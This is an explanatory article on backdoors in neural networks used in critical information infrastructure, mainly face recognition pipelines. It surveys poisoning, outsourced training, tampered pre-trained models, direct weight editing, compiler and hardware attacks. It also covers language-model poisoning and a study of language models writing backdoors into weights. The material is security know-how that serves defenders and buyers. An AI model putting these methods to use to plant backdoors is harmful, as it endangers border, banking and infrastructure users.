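# Neural networks in critical information infrastructure: backdoors and security requirements in face, iris and voice recognition and unmanned vehicles

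## Critical information infrastructure, neural classifiers and backdoors

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on weights, which are numbers adjusted by training on many examples. Banks, airports and employers use neural networks to recognise people by face, iris or voice, and unmanned vehicles use them to detect what is on the road and steer. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that somebody has trained or written into the network's weights. The network answers normally unless its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, which makes it give the answer the attacker chose. A backdoor can do the most damage in critical information infrastructure, meaning the information systems, networks and control systems whose failure would harm essential services, the economy, security or life.

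Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025), in the survey *SoK*, trained backdoors into five designs of face recognition network. On ordinary photographs the tampered networks made mistakes at about the same rates as clean ones, so an acceptance test with normal faces would not reveal the backdoor. But when photographs of two different people both carried the trigger pattern, the networks matched them as the same person in up to 100% of comparisons. At a guarded entrance, an insider with a right to enter could register his face while wearing the pattern, and anyone who wore it afterwards could pass as him.

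The attack depends on that insider, and the 100% figure applies to the recognition network alone. Fewer triggered faces got through once the researchers put a face detector and a liveness check (a component that tries to reject printed or replayed faces) in front of it. Triggers can look ordinary. Raj, Pal and Arora (2025), in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, used green sunglasses and a red hat, and *From Detection to Correction* (2025) adds makeup. In 2019 the University of Chicago's *Computer scientists design way to close ‘backdoors’ in AI-based security systems* reported no documented criminal uses, and the results of Le Roux and colleagues come from a laboratory.

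### What counts as critical information infrastructure

Russia's Federal Law 187-FZ, *On the Security of Critical Information Infrastructure of the Russian Federation* (2017), defines critical information infrastructure (CII) as "objects" and the telecommunication networks that connect them. An object is an information system, data network or automated control system that belongs to a state body, a state institution or a Russian legal entity that owns, rents or otherwise lawfully holds systems working in one of fourteen fields. The fields are health care, science, transport, communications, energy, the registration of real estate rights, banking and other finance, the fuel and energy complex, nuclear energy, and the defence, space, mining, metallurgical and chemical industries. Russian companies that link such systems also qualify as owners. *Overview Of Key Security Developments in Critical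 Information Infrastructure (CII)* (Smakova, Rozhkov and Soloviova, 2026) reports that individual entrepreneurs stopped qualifying on 1 September 2025.

Owners must categorise their own objects by the harm a failure could do to people's life and health, the state's political interests, the economy, the environment, or defence and public order. Each object falls into one of three categories or none. An object that has a category and an entry in the state register is a "significant object" and must meet security requirements specific to such objects.

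These definitions do not mention neural networks. The law covers a network as a component of someone's system, so the same face recognition software is part of CII when used at a bank's entrance but not when used in a clothes shop. For unmanned vehicles, coverage depends on who owns them. The law does not apply to a private person who owns a car, but a transport company's system for steering a driverless fleet is plausibly an automated control system in the field of transport.

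China's Cybersecurity Law and 2021 regulations use the same term for important network facilities and information systems whose damage could seriously endanger national security, the economy or public welfare. The nearest EU terms apply to organisations. The NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity covers "essential" and "important" entities, and a companion directive on resilience covers "critical entities". The United States uses "critical infrastructure", which a 2001 statute defines as systems and assets, physical or virtual, so vital that their loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health or safety.

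### Why face, iris, voice and unmanned cars

Menisov, Lomako and Dudkin (2022), of the Mozhaisky Military Aerospace Academy in St Petersburg, write that neural networks play an integral part in critical information infrastructure (CII), in tasks from face and iris recognition to voice interfaces and the control of unmanned cars. Their paper, *A method for protecting neural networks from computer backdoor attacks based on the trigger identification*, proposes a way to find and remove backdoors.

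The list appeared earlier in *Neural Cleanse*, a 2019 paper by Wang, Yao and colleagues, which Menisov and colleagues cite for part of their method. *Neural Cleanse* begins with almost the same sentence, but it refers to "critical applications" instead of CII and also lists home assistants and the making of artistic images. The grouping is therefore a set of examples repeated from one introduction to another. Neither paper bases it on a survey of systems in use at borders or in power stations, and neither tests all four uses. Wang and colleagues experimented on handwritten digits, traffic signs and faces, and Menisov and colleagues on aerial photographs, digits and faces. Each use needs its own evidence, because a result on faces may not hold for irises and is even less likely to hold for steering.

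Face recognition, at least, is used in infrastructure. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) already cited its use for checking boarding passes and passports, opening mobile banking apps and replacing staff badges. *From Detection to Correction* gives a more recent example, Australia's SmartGates, which check travellers at the border.

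### How a neural classifier reaches a decision

A neural classifier turns an input into a decision by arithmetic. In the networks that Le Roux and colleagues tested, the input is a cropped face of 112 by 112 pixels in three colours, or 37,632 numbers. The first layer multiplies these numbers by its weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function, such as one that sets negative values to zero. Each later layer does the same with the results of the layer before it. Training adjusts the weights until the errors on the training examples become small. Nobody specifies which features of a face should count or can read them off the weights afterwards. Wang and colleagues see this as the root of the backdoor problem, because a tester can confirm that the network gives the right answers for a given set of images but has no guarantee about untested images.

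What comes out of the last layer depends on the task. In closed-set recognition the network chooses among people it met in training. It produces one score for each of them, and the highest score wins. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, write this as

F(x) = arg max f(x),

where x is the input, f(x) the list of scores, and "arg max" the position of the largest score in the list. A network that reads traffic signs can work in the same way, with kinds of sign in place of people.

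In open-set recognition the people at the gate never appeared in the training data. The network then produces an embedding, a list of numbers (512 of them in the networks of Le Roux and colleagues), and training has arranged matters so that two pictures of one person get similar lists and pictures of different people get dissimilar ones. At enrolment the system stores a person's embedding. When somebody later claims to be that person, it computes a fresh embedding and compares the two, commonly by their cosine similarity:

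s(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

The value is 1 when the two lists, treated as arrows in space, point the same way, and it falls as the angle between them grows. The system declares a match if s reaches a threshold t. Adding a new employee requires storing one embedding and no retraining, which is why border gates and banks need open-set recognition.

Much of the research on backdoors used closed sets, so its results show that an attack is possible in principle but are little evidence by themselves of how a working gate would behave. In *Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems*, Voth, Dane and colleagues (2025) found that closed-set attacks did well on simple classification but poorly on open-set recognition, and they had to design a new training objective to implant a backdoor. Le Roux and colleagues then did so by altering only the training data, in the scheme that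 requires an insider to enrol with the trigger.

Comparison by threshold can go wrong in two ways. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts; many papers call it the false acceptance rate. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons of one person with himself that the system wrongly rejects. Suppose that ten comparisons of a person with himself give the similarities 0.91, 0.88, 0.84, 0.80, 0.77, 0.73, 0.69, 0.64, 0.58 and 0.47, and ten comparisons between strangers give 0.62, 0.51, 0.44, 0.38, 0.33, 0.29, 0.24, 0.18, 0.12 and 0.05. These are invented numbers, and the threshold does the following with them:

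| Threshold | False match rate | False non-match rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 20% (0.62 and 0.51 get in) | 10% (0.47 stays out) |
| 0.60 | 10% (0.62 gets in) | 20% (0.58 and 0.47 stay out) |
| 0.65 | 0% | 30% (0.64, 0.58 and 0.47 stay out) |

A nuclear plant would choose the bottom row and accept that some staff have to try twice. Real systems work with far smaller rates. Le Roux and colleagues follow the practice of the US standards institute NIST and report how many genuine users a network rejects when its false match rate is one in 1,000 or one in 10,000. Even at the stricter rate, a stranger has a much higher chance of matching somebody if the system searches a whole gallery instead of checking one claimed identity. With 5,000 people enrolled, that chance would be 1 − 0.9999^5000, or about 39%, if the comparisons were independent.

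Testers compute both error rates on faces without a trigger, so they miss the backdoor. In the attack of Le Roux and colleagues, the backdoor reserves a region of the embedding space for faces with the trigger. If two different people carry the trigger, their embeddings are close together in that region. The backdoor barely changes the embeddings of other faces, so the published error rates stay about the same.

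### What a backdoor is not

Wang and colleagues define a backdoor as a hidden pattern trained into a network that produces unexpected behaviour if and only if a trigger is present. People most often confuse it with an adversarial example, an input altered to fool a network that nobody has tampered with.

Researchers have used glasses both to fool networks that have no backdoor and to trigger backdoors. *Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey, traces physical attacks on face recognition back to Sharif and colleagues, who computed a texture for eyeglass frames that made a network without a backdoor fail to recognise the wearer or take him for someone else. Chen and colleagues used ordinary reading glasses from a shop and made a small addition to the network's training data. The network then recognised different people in those glasses as one person chosen by the attacker, while another pair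 had no such effect.

Wang and colleagues, and later Menisov and colleagues, offer a further criterion: an adversarial change works only on the image it was made for, while a trigger works on any image. This does not always separate backdoors from adversarial examples. *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (2024) describes as a backdoor a pattern that an insider wears at enrolment and that afterwards lets any other wearer through, without the attacker needing access to the network's training. Le Roux and colleagues, who rebuilt the attack, class it as an adversarial example, which is more accurate because the network is clean. Whether anyone has changed the network also matters in practice, because replacing a backdoored network with a clean one ends the attack, whereas a clean replacement may be just as open to adversarial examples.

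A presentation attack presents the sensor with a fake, such as a printed face, a patterned contact lens or a recorded voice. It also requires no tampering. Face recognition networks learn to tolerate changes in pose, expression and lighting. According to *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (2025), this tolerance may also lead them to accept a photograph of the user, so a liveness check has to come first.

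The liveness check is often a neural network itself, so it can also contain a backdoor. Le Roux and colleagues put backdoors in liveness checks, which then accepted up to 100% of the fake faces that carried the trigger. A single attack can also deceive both recognition and the liveness check without a backdoor. *Ghost Attack* (2026) does this by using a reflection between the camera and the face to lay another person's features over the attacker's.

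Malicious code in a model file is a different problem from a backdoor in the network's weights. Some formats for storing networks, including those based on Python's pickle, can hold instructions that the computer executes as soon as somebody loads the file. Such code can steal data or open a remote connection. A scanner can search for it, and a format that stores only numbers keeps it out. Neither precaution works against a backdoor in the weights, which consists of numbers and only changes the network's answers. Chen and colleagues compare this kind of backdoor with the traditional software backdoor, which lets an intruder in on a secret password. In a network, the trigger takes the place of the password, and there is no suspicious code to find.

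Menisov and colleagues blur this distinction when they describe backdoors as defects that allow unauthorised access to data or remote control of a network. But every attack in their experiments only makes a classifier give a wrong label.

### The two numbers that measure a backdoor

Researchers judge a backdoor by the network's accuracy on clean inputs, which are test inputs without a trigger, and by the attack success rate. An attacker wants the accuracy on clean inputs to equal that of an untampered network. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the network gives the attacker's chosen answer. Guo and colleagues exclude inputs that already belong to the chosen class, since those would count as successes even without a backdoor. The open-set attack with an insider has no fixed list of answers, so Le Roux and colleagues instead use the false match rate between different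 people who both carry the trigger.

Menisov and colleagues report both numbers for three closed-set classifiers, with a small patch in the corner of the image as the trigger:

| Images | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy with backdoor | Clean accuracy without backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerial photographs | 97.41% | 87.19% | 92.59% |
| Handwritten digits | 99.88% | 86.99% | 98.11% |
| Faces | 99.96% | 44.65% | 54.22% |

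The triggers almost always worked, but the backdoors lowered the networks' accuracy by 5 to 11 percentage points. A buyer who knew that a digit classifier should be 98% accurate would question one that was only 87% accurate. The face classifier performed poorly even without a backdoor, so its results are poor evidence about the systems used at borders.

Better-made backdoors do not worsen results on routine tests. One liveness network of Le Roux and colleagues had an equal error rate (the error rate at the threshold where it accepts fake faces as often as it rejects real ones) of 2.8% when clean. With a backdoor triggered by a pair of glasses, the rate was 2.2%, so a customer comparing the two on the routine test would have chosen the tampered network. That network accepted every fake face that wore the glasses.

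## How a backdoor gets into a network and why ordinary tests miss it

An attacker can plant a backdoor at almost any point between the collection of the training data and the network's daily use. Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, sorted the known routes into six groups, which cover every stage except testing, when the attacker wants the network to behave well. Some routes may require only a few altered training examples, while others may require access to the whole training process, the finished weights, or the software and machines that run them. Suppliers do much of the development work, so an operator of CII may control none of these until the system arrives.

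### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning means altering part of the training data so that the network learns unwanted behaviour. It needs the least access. The firm that collects face pictures or voice recordings for a bank or border gate could do it, as could the contractor who labels them or anyone who can post pictures on a website from which the developer gathers data. When organisations train a shared network but keep their own data private, any participant can poison the result, and, as Gao and colleagues point out, the central server cannot inspect the data.

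To make a poisoned example, the attacker adds the trigger to an ordinary one. Guo and colleagues give a general formula for pictures. For the pixel in row i and column j,

x̃ᵢⱼ = λvᵢⱼ + (1 − λ)xᵢⱼ where mᵢⱼ = 1,

x̃ᵢⱼ = xᵢⱼ where mᵢⱼ = 0.

Here x is the original picture, v is the trigger pattern and x̃ is the result. The mask m is 1 at the pixels the trigger covers. The number λ, between 0 and 1, is the trigger's opacity, so its transparency is 1 − λ. If a pixel has brightness 200 and the trigger is black (0), λ = 1 turns the pixel black, as an opaque sticker would, while λ = 0.2 only darkens it to 160.

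In the simplest attack the attacker also relabels these pictures, so that photographs of many different people with the trigger all carry the name of one employee. Training looks for the weights with the smallest total error, and that total now has two parts:

total error = Σ L(f(x), y) over clean examples + Σ L(f(x̃), t) over poisoned examples.

L measures how far the network's answer is from the label, y is the correct label and t is the label the attacker chose. The poisoned pictures show different faces but share the trigger, so the network can reduce the second sum by responding to the trigger. Answering t every time would also reduce the second sum, but it would increase the first. With weights that keep both sums small, the network recognises people normally when there is no trigger and answers t when there is one. Ordinary training finds these weights without anyone programming the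 rule, and the trainer need not know that some of the pictures are poisoned.

Anyone who looks through the data can easily spot relabelled pictures. A clean-label attack avoids this problem by putting the trigger only on pictures that already belong to the target class, so every label is correct. However, the network learns to rely on the trigger less strongly, because the person's own features are already enough to predict the label.

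### How much poisoned data is enough

An attacker may need about the same number of poisoned examples to plant a backdoor however large the training set is. Researchers used to give the amount as a poisoning rate, the share of training examples that the attacker has altered, which suggested that large training sets were safer because even a small share of them is a lot of data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, the largest with 13 billion weights. The trigger was a phrase that made a model produce gibberish. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it worked at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a model with 13 billion weights, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training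 text.

*SilentCall* (2026) also found that whether a backdoor takes hold depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, this time when further training an existing language model to use software tools. In 161 training runs, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data. Backdoors became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples. Near the boundary, the outcome depended on the run's random seed. Clean data still mattered because it taught the model to behave normally without the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the backdoor was no longer hidden.

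The two thresholds differ by a factor of three or more, so neither is universal, and both come from language models. They still suggest to buyers of recognition systems that adding clean data may not make a fixed number of poisoned examples harmless. For images, the figures are mostly given as shares of the training data. *CIS-BA* (2025) backdoored an object detector using a person holding an umbrella overhead as the trigger, and the attack's success levelled off once the poisoning rate passed 0.9%. In one early face attack that Guo and colleagues describe, poisoning about one example in 10,000 was enough. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that a single poisoned example can suffice for certain simple models and networks.

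Sometimes an attacker poisons too little data for the backdoor to work reliably, especially in clean-label attacks. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) reports two such attacks on image classifiers that had success rates of only 48.18% and 1.78% when a tenth of the target class was poisoned, so the experimenters had to raise the share to half. The amount needed also depends on the task. In *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025), poisoning 1–2% of a set of film reviews gave nearly complete success. On a hate-speech dataset, poisoning 0.5% had no effect, and poisoning 10% gave a success rate of about 60%. An operator therefore cannot name an amount of unchecked data that is safe for every network.

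### Outsourced training

An outside trainer has far more freedom than someone who can only slip examples into the training data, because the trainer sees all the data, sets the labels and can change the training objective. In CII, this trainer may be the vendor of the recognition software, a research institute under contract or a cloud company that trains networks for customers. Gao and colleagues consider outside training the easiest way to insert a backdoor, partly because the trainer can add a term to the objective that helps the backdoor evade known detection methods.

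*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) is an early description of this case. A customer sends a network design and training data to a trainer, who returns the weights. The customer then measures the network's accuracy on held-out examples and accepts it if it reaches an agreed figure. The trainer never sees those examples and does not need them to plant a backdoor that passes the test.

The first experiment used handwritten digits, with a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner as the trigger. It covered all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. On clean digits, the error rate was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network without the backdoor, and in some cases it was lower. On digits with the extra pixel, the network gave the attacker's answer at least 99.91% of the time. In another version, which turned every digit into the next one up, the average error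 on clean digits was 0.48%, against 0.50% for the network without the backdoor, so a customer would have had no reason to reject the backdoored network.

Gu and colleagues admit that the digit experiment is a toy, but it let them examine the network's internals. Some of the small pattern detectors in the first layer responded only to the trigger. An attacker could get the same effect by adding a second network to detect the trigger, but the customer would notice the changed design. The poisoned training instead built the second network's function into the original network's weights. Gu and colleagues then repeated the attack with traffic signs.

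### A tampered pre-trained network

Few developers train a large network from scratch. Most download one that somebody else has trained and adapt it. An attacker can download the same network, add a backdoor and publish the altered copy, and some backdoors survive the developer's adaptation. Anybody who can get a developer to pick the altered copy can attack this way, so the integrator who chose the base network for the gate or the vehicle is the person to ask about this risk.

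In 2018 Liu, Ma and colleagues showed in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* that such an attacker does not need the original training data. They started from a published face recognition network, found an internal unit that the chosen trigger area could strongly influence, and computed a pattern for that area that activated the unit. They made substitute training pictures by adjusting an average face until the network classified it as a given person with high confidence. They then retrained some of the layers on these pictures, with and without the trigger. The substitutes mostly did not look like the people they stood for, but training on them roughly preserved the network's normal behaviour.

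The same method worked on networks that recognize speech, a person's age and the attitude of a sentence, and on a network that steers a car in a driving simulator. On average, the altered networks made 2.35% more errors on ordinary test data. When the trigger was present, the face network gave the attacker's chosen answer for 95.5% of pictures from its original dataset and for all pictures from another dataset.

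Size and transparency mattered a good deal. In the face experiments, a trigger covering 4% of the picture succeeded 71.5% of the time on the original dataset and cost the network 22.8 percentage points of ordinary accuracy, which a buyer would surely notice. At 10% of the picture it always succeeded and cost nothing. When the researchers held the size fixed and varied the transparency, the results on the original dataset were:

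| Transparency of the trigger | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 98.8% |
| 30% | 86.8% |
| 50% | 59.2% |
| 70% | 36.2% |

Liu and colleagues took 5,000 minutes, or about three and a half days, to make the substitute pictures for the face network, although they write that their attack takes less than a day even on a very complex network. They did this on a laptop, and the other networks took hours. The attacker also had to accept the pattern the method computed, since arbitrary logos worked poorly.

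A tampered network can score higher than the original, which is perhaps the most useful finding for a buyer. When the researchers also retrained the face network on the public data that buyers would use for comparison, its accuracy was 1.6 points higher than the untampered version's. The trigger then worked less often on the original dataset, 67.2% of the time, but that is still enough for an attacker who can try twice.

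A digital signature can show that a file has not changed since its publisher signed it, so it would reveal that a republished copy had been altered, but not that the publisher had put in a backdoor before signing. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), the public repository Hugging Face has introduced signing for models, but few publishers use it, and no standard integrity check works across platforms.

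### Editing the weights directly

An attacker who can write to the weight file may be able to insert a backdoor without training the network. In a CII supply chain, the people with this access include the vendor's staff who build a release, the administrators of the update server, and the operator's own administrators. In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) changed weights directly in four network designs and kept the attack success rate above 96% on four datasets. In the same year, Guo and colleagues left such methods out of their survey because they considered them inflexible and of limited interest.

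More recent work undermines that judgement. In *DF-LoGiT*, Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) edited vision transformers, a newer kind of image network that divides a picture into patches and calculates how the patches relate to one another. They set aside one number in the network's internal description of the picture, made the trigger raise it, and made the network's last block favour the attacker's answer whenever that number was high. The attack succeeded in nearly 100% of cases with a negligible loss of ordinary accuracy. It used no data, and the editing took milliseconds. The trigger can also require several patches together, so a tester who found only one of them would see nothing unusual.

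This still took expertise. In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, Wang, Lu and Li (2026) tested whether a general-purpose language model could supply it. They gave five such models the weights of small networks and a plain-language description of the backdoor they wanted. The models could not run the networks and had no examples of the task. All five put a working backdoor into a digit classifier, in one case by changing six numbers. Only OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also succeeded on a classifier of small photographs and a small language model that sorted news, reaching 100% success on all three. These targets are much simpler than a border gate's face network, and an attacker still needs write access, but may no longer need to know how to build a backdoor.

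### Compromised tools and hardware

A buyer who has a trustworthy weight file still depends on the software around it. Developers build networks with large public frameworks, which load packages written by many other people. Gao and colleagues note that an attacker who tampers with this code does not need access to the data or the network and could reach the largest number of victims. The packages' maintainers, and anyone who takes over their accounts, could do this. *DiffusionHijack* (2026) demonstrates such an attack on image generators. The attack alters the component that produces random numbers and leaves the weights identical, bit for bit, to the official release. A face recogniser does not normally use random numbers to reach a decision, so this particular attack would not carry over, but it shows that a system can be compromised even when its weight file passes every check.

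A backdoor can also stay inactive until the network is compiled. A compiler translates a neural network into fast code for a particular chip and changes the order of some calculations. Because computers round their results, the order can slightly change the answer. In common double-precision arithmetic, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, built networks that magnify such differences. Before compilation, the trigger had no effect and four backdoor detectors found nothing. After an official, unmodified compiler processed the networks, the trigger worked every time. The researchers showed this for six networks and three compilers.

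The attacker here is the network's supplier, not the compiler's makers. An operator who has only the original file examined has not checked the compiled version that is installed. The same researchers also report "natural triggers" in 31 of 100 popular public networks. These are inputs whose two highest scores were so close that rounding changed which one was highest. Nobody planted them, and they are a much smaller worry.

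Hardware attacks change the weights while the network is running. In the best-known method, Rowhammer, a program reads certain rows of a memory chip so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) notes that hardware faults in general require the attacker to have a program on the same machine or physical access to it. The attacker could be another customer of a shared cloud server, or a maintenance technician. *ROBBIN* (2026) gives one reason earlier designs are hard to carry out. Only about 0.05% of memory cells are vulnerable, and they are different ones on every chip, so a backdoor that works on one device may fail on the next. Inspecting the weight file before installation would miss the attack because the file is still clean at that point.

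### Why an acceptance test passes a backdoored network

Suppose that a border agency tests a face network on N comparisons and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent of each other, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^N. The upper limit for p, with 95% confidence, is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives N ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/N. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With N = 30,000 the limit is 0.0001, or one failure in 10,000 comparisons. (Thirty thousand comparisons among a few hundred volunteers are not independent, and the real limit would be higher.)

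The calculation is sound, but it applies only to inputs like those in the test. If one traveller in ten million wears the trigger and the network always lets him through, the failure rate over all travellers is still only about one in ten million, well within the agency's limit. A test ten times as large would lower the limit for ordinary travellers to one in 100,000, but it would probably still include no traveller with the trigger. The agency would have a 95% chance of encountering the trigger in 30,000 tests only if about one traveller in 10,000 wore it, and an attacker can easily choose something rarer.

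Trying random patterns does not help much either. A black-and-white patch of 10 by 10 pixels can take 2^100 forms, or about 1.3 × 10^30, before counting its possible positions or other colours. A network may also respond to patterns that resemble the trigger, which would make the search easier, but in the language models studied by Souly and colleagues, similar-looking triggers mostly had no effect.

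An acceptance test is still worth running, because it can catch clumsy backdoors that lower ordinary accuracy, like those of Menisov and colleagues.

### What the attacker still needs

Most of these routes are available only before the system goes into service. An attacker who cannot tamper with the running machine or a later update has to act before then, when he may not know which network the operator will choose or how the integrator will adapt it. Further training can also weaken a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues kept training backdoored language models on clean text, the attack success rate slowly fell, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples.

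The trigger must also still work after the sensor records it. At a gate, the attacker cannot edit pixels, so he has to wear or carry the trigger, and the camera records it at an angle, from a distance and in whatever light there is. Gao and colleagues conclude that invisible triggers rarely work under these conditions. Guo and colleagues describe a method that hides the trigger in the least significant bit of each pixel. It succeeded 96.6% of the time on digital images, but no one could wear such a pattern in front of a camera. If the system accepts files, for instance when a bank lets new customers upload a photograph from home, the attacker controls every pixel and an invisible trigger may be enough.

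## Face recognition

A face recognition system either checks a claimed identity or searches a gallery of enrolled people for a matching face. An automated passport gate checks a claimed identity by comparing the traveller's face with the photograph in the passport's chip, and it opens if they match. In October 2025, 29 European countries began introducing the EU's Entry/Exit System, which stores face images and fingerprints of short-stay visitors from outside the EU. Border guards can compare a returning visitor with the stored record, so a false match could let someone travel on another person's history of entries and exits.

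Russia's Unified Biometric System, a state database, holds face images and voice recordings that banks and other organisations can use to identify customers remotely. A false match there could let someone open an account or approve a transaction in another person's name. Passengers on the Moscow metro can pay by face, and a single false match charges a stranger one fare. At an industrial site, a match unlocks a turnstile or a control room, and the harm from a false match depends on what the person admitted can reach. Chen and colleagues named the Chinese company Baidu as an early employer that let staff in by face instead of badge.

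These systems also differ in how they add faces to their databases, which may matter more for backdoors than the systems' size. A passport photograph has to meet rules about headgear and glasses, while a service that enrols customers through their phones may accept an unsupervised picture taken at home.

### From the camera to the decision

Much of the evidence on backdoors in complete face recognition systems comes from *Survivability of Backdoor Attacks on Unconstrained Face Recognition Systems* (Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues, 2025), the first version of the *SoK* paper discussed above. The researchers, from the French technology company Thales and the research institute Inria, revised it in January 2026 for SaTML, an IEEE conference on secure machine learning. The systems they study have five steps, three of which use a neural network.

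The detector receives the whole camera picture, scaled to 640 by 640 pixels. It returns a box around each face and the positions of five landmarks (the eyes, the nose and the two corners of the mouth). The alignment step uses ordinary geometry to rotate and scale the face based on these landmarks, so that the eyes and mouth are always in the same places. The liveness check then takes the aligned face at 224 by 224 pixels and computes one score for "live" and one for "fake". If the "live" score is higher, the recognition network (the paper calls it a feature extractor) turns a smaller version of the face into an embedding, and the matcher compares it with the stored embeddings.

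An attacker can therefore tamper with any of three networks, which the operator may have bought from three suppliers. But the trigger also has to get past the other two. A detector may miss a face with a strange pattern on it, and a liveness check may classify the face as fake because of the pattern. Experiments on a single network do not test whether a trigger would get past the others.

### What the glasses attack of 2017 left open

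Chen and colleagues assumed a weak attacker, who could add a few pictures to the training set but knew neither the network's design nor the rest of its training data. About 50 poisoned pictures in a set of about 600,000, or 0.008%, were enough for a pattern such as the reading glasses to succeed more than 90% of the time. If the trigger was one particular picture, five poisoned pictures were enough. The researchers also made the attack work in front of a camera, which few earlier studies of poisoning had tried.

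In these experiments, the network chose from a fixed list of people, and the attacker picked a victim from that list, such as the head of a company. A border gate's recognition network uses such a list only in training. The developer adds a last layer that assigns names from the list, then removes it before delivery, along with any backdoor that works only in that layer. Even a backdoor that survives in the embedding would match the attacker to someone from the training set, who is probably unknown to the gate's operator and has no right to enter.

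Some later researchers attacked embeddings but kept the victim fixed. Le Roux and colleagues describe work by Unnervik and others in which the network gives one chosen attacker, when wearing the trigger, the embedding of one chosen victim. Both people have to be in the training data, so the attacker must know who the victim will be before the network is trained.

The open-set attack with an insider avoids this because the victim is chosen at enrolment instead. The 2017 results made such an attack plausible, but they could not show that a network would learn to give all triggered faces similar embeddings, or that a triggered face would reach the recognition network at all.

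### Twenty pipelines and fifteen attacks

Le Roux and colleagues combined two detectors, two liveness networks and five recognition networks into 20 pipelines. They trained the recognition networks on 5.8 million pictures of 85,742 people and the liveness networks on a public collection of real and fake faces. They tested the complete pipelines on 4,096 pictures, half of them live and half fake, of 256 people. These gave more than 250,000 pairs of pictures showing different people.

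The researchers tried 15 attacks: four on the detector, four on the liveness check, six on the recognition network, and one that tampers with no network. Each pipeline had at most one network with a backdoor. Some triggers were patches covering at most a tenth of the face. Others were a faint wave pattern over the entire face, which the researchers concede an attacker could hardly produce in real life.

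The attacks on the detector were new. In a "landmark shift" attack, the trigger makes the detector output rotated landmarks, so alignment rotates the face incorrectly and the later networks receive a tilted image unlike those in their training data. In a "face generation" attack, the detector identifies the trigger itself as a face and passes on the patch.

When tested in isolation, nearly all the detectors and liveness networks learned their backdoors, and attacks on the detectors succeeded up to 99.6% of the time. The recognition networks learned theirs when the poisoned pictures were labelled with a false name and the attack relied on an insider, but some of the other attacks on them failed. Ordinary tests showed little sign of the backdoors, though some results did change. With the threshold set for one false match in 10,000, a patch backdoor lowered the false non-match rate of the most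 accurate recognition network from 8.2% to 7.3%, but raised that of the smaller MobileFaceNet from 15.3% to 20.1%. A buyer with a clean copy of MobileFaceNet for comparison might have questioned that increase.

### How often a triggered face gets through

To score a whole pipeline, Le Roux and colleagues multiply three shares:

survival rate = D × L × M.

D is the detector's score on faces with the trigger (its average precision, which is close to the share of faces it finds). L is the share that the liveness check passes as live, and M is the share of pairs of different people, both with the trigger, that the recognition network matches. For a pipeline with a tampered detector and the wave pattern as the trigger, the result is

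0.974 × 0.976 × 0.983 = 93.4%.

With a clean detector, a tampered recognition network and a patch as the trigger, it is

0.990 × 0.205 × 0.978 = 19.8%.

In the second case, the backdoor makes the recognition network match 97.8% of the pairs that reach it. But the clean liveness check rejects four out of five faces first, because it classifies live people wearing a patch as fake. It blocks them even though it was not designed to detect triggers.

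These two results differ in both the trigger and the tampered part, so they alone do not show that the detector is the better target. The table gives more combinations for the same pipeline. Its last column shows what happens when only the liveness network changes.

| Tampered part and trigger | Detector score | Passes liveness check | Strangers match | Survival rate | With the other liveness network |
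|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector (landmark shift), wave | 97.4% | 97.6% | 98.3% | 93.4% | 0.9% |
| Detector (landmark shift), patch | 99.5% | 35.5% | 83.3% | 29.4% | 0.6% |
| Detector (face generation), half-transparent patch | 99.9% | 58.3% | 99.7% | 58.1% | 27.6% |
| Liveness check, glasses | 97.0% | 86.6% | 62.5% | 52.5% | 40.3% |
| Recognition network, wave | 94.2% | 79.4% | 95.3% | 71.3% | 68.4% |
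| Recognition network, patch | 99.0% | 20.5% | 97.8% | 19.8% | 20.8% |

The choice of trigger accounts for much of the gap. A backdoor in the recognition network works far better with the wave (71.3%) than with the patch (19.8%), and a backdoor in the detector loses most of its advantage with a patch. Still, for the same kind of trigger, the detector attacks did better in this pipeline. Le Roux and colleagues conclude that the recognition network, the focus of most earlier work, may not be the most attractive target.

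The 93.4% result depends on the liveness network. With the other one, only 1.6% of the crooked faces passed as live and the attack practically failed, so an attacker who supplies the detector would want to know which liveness check the integrator will use. Averaged over all 20 pipelines, the July 2025 version reports 36.5% for this attack and 74.8% for face generation with the wave. Wearable or handheld triggers did worse on average, at about 20% for a patch used against a tampered detector or recognition network and 36.5% for the glasses.

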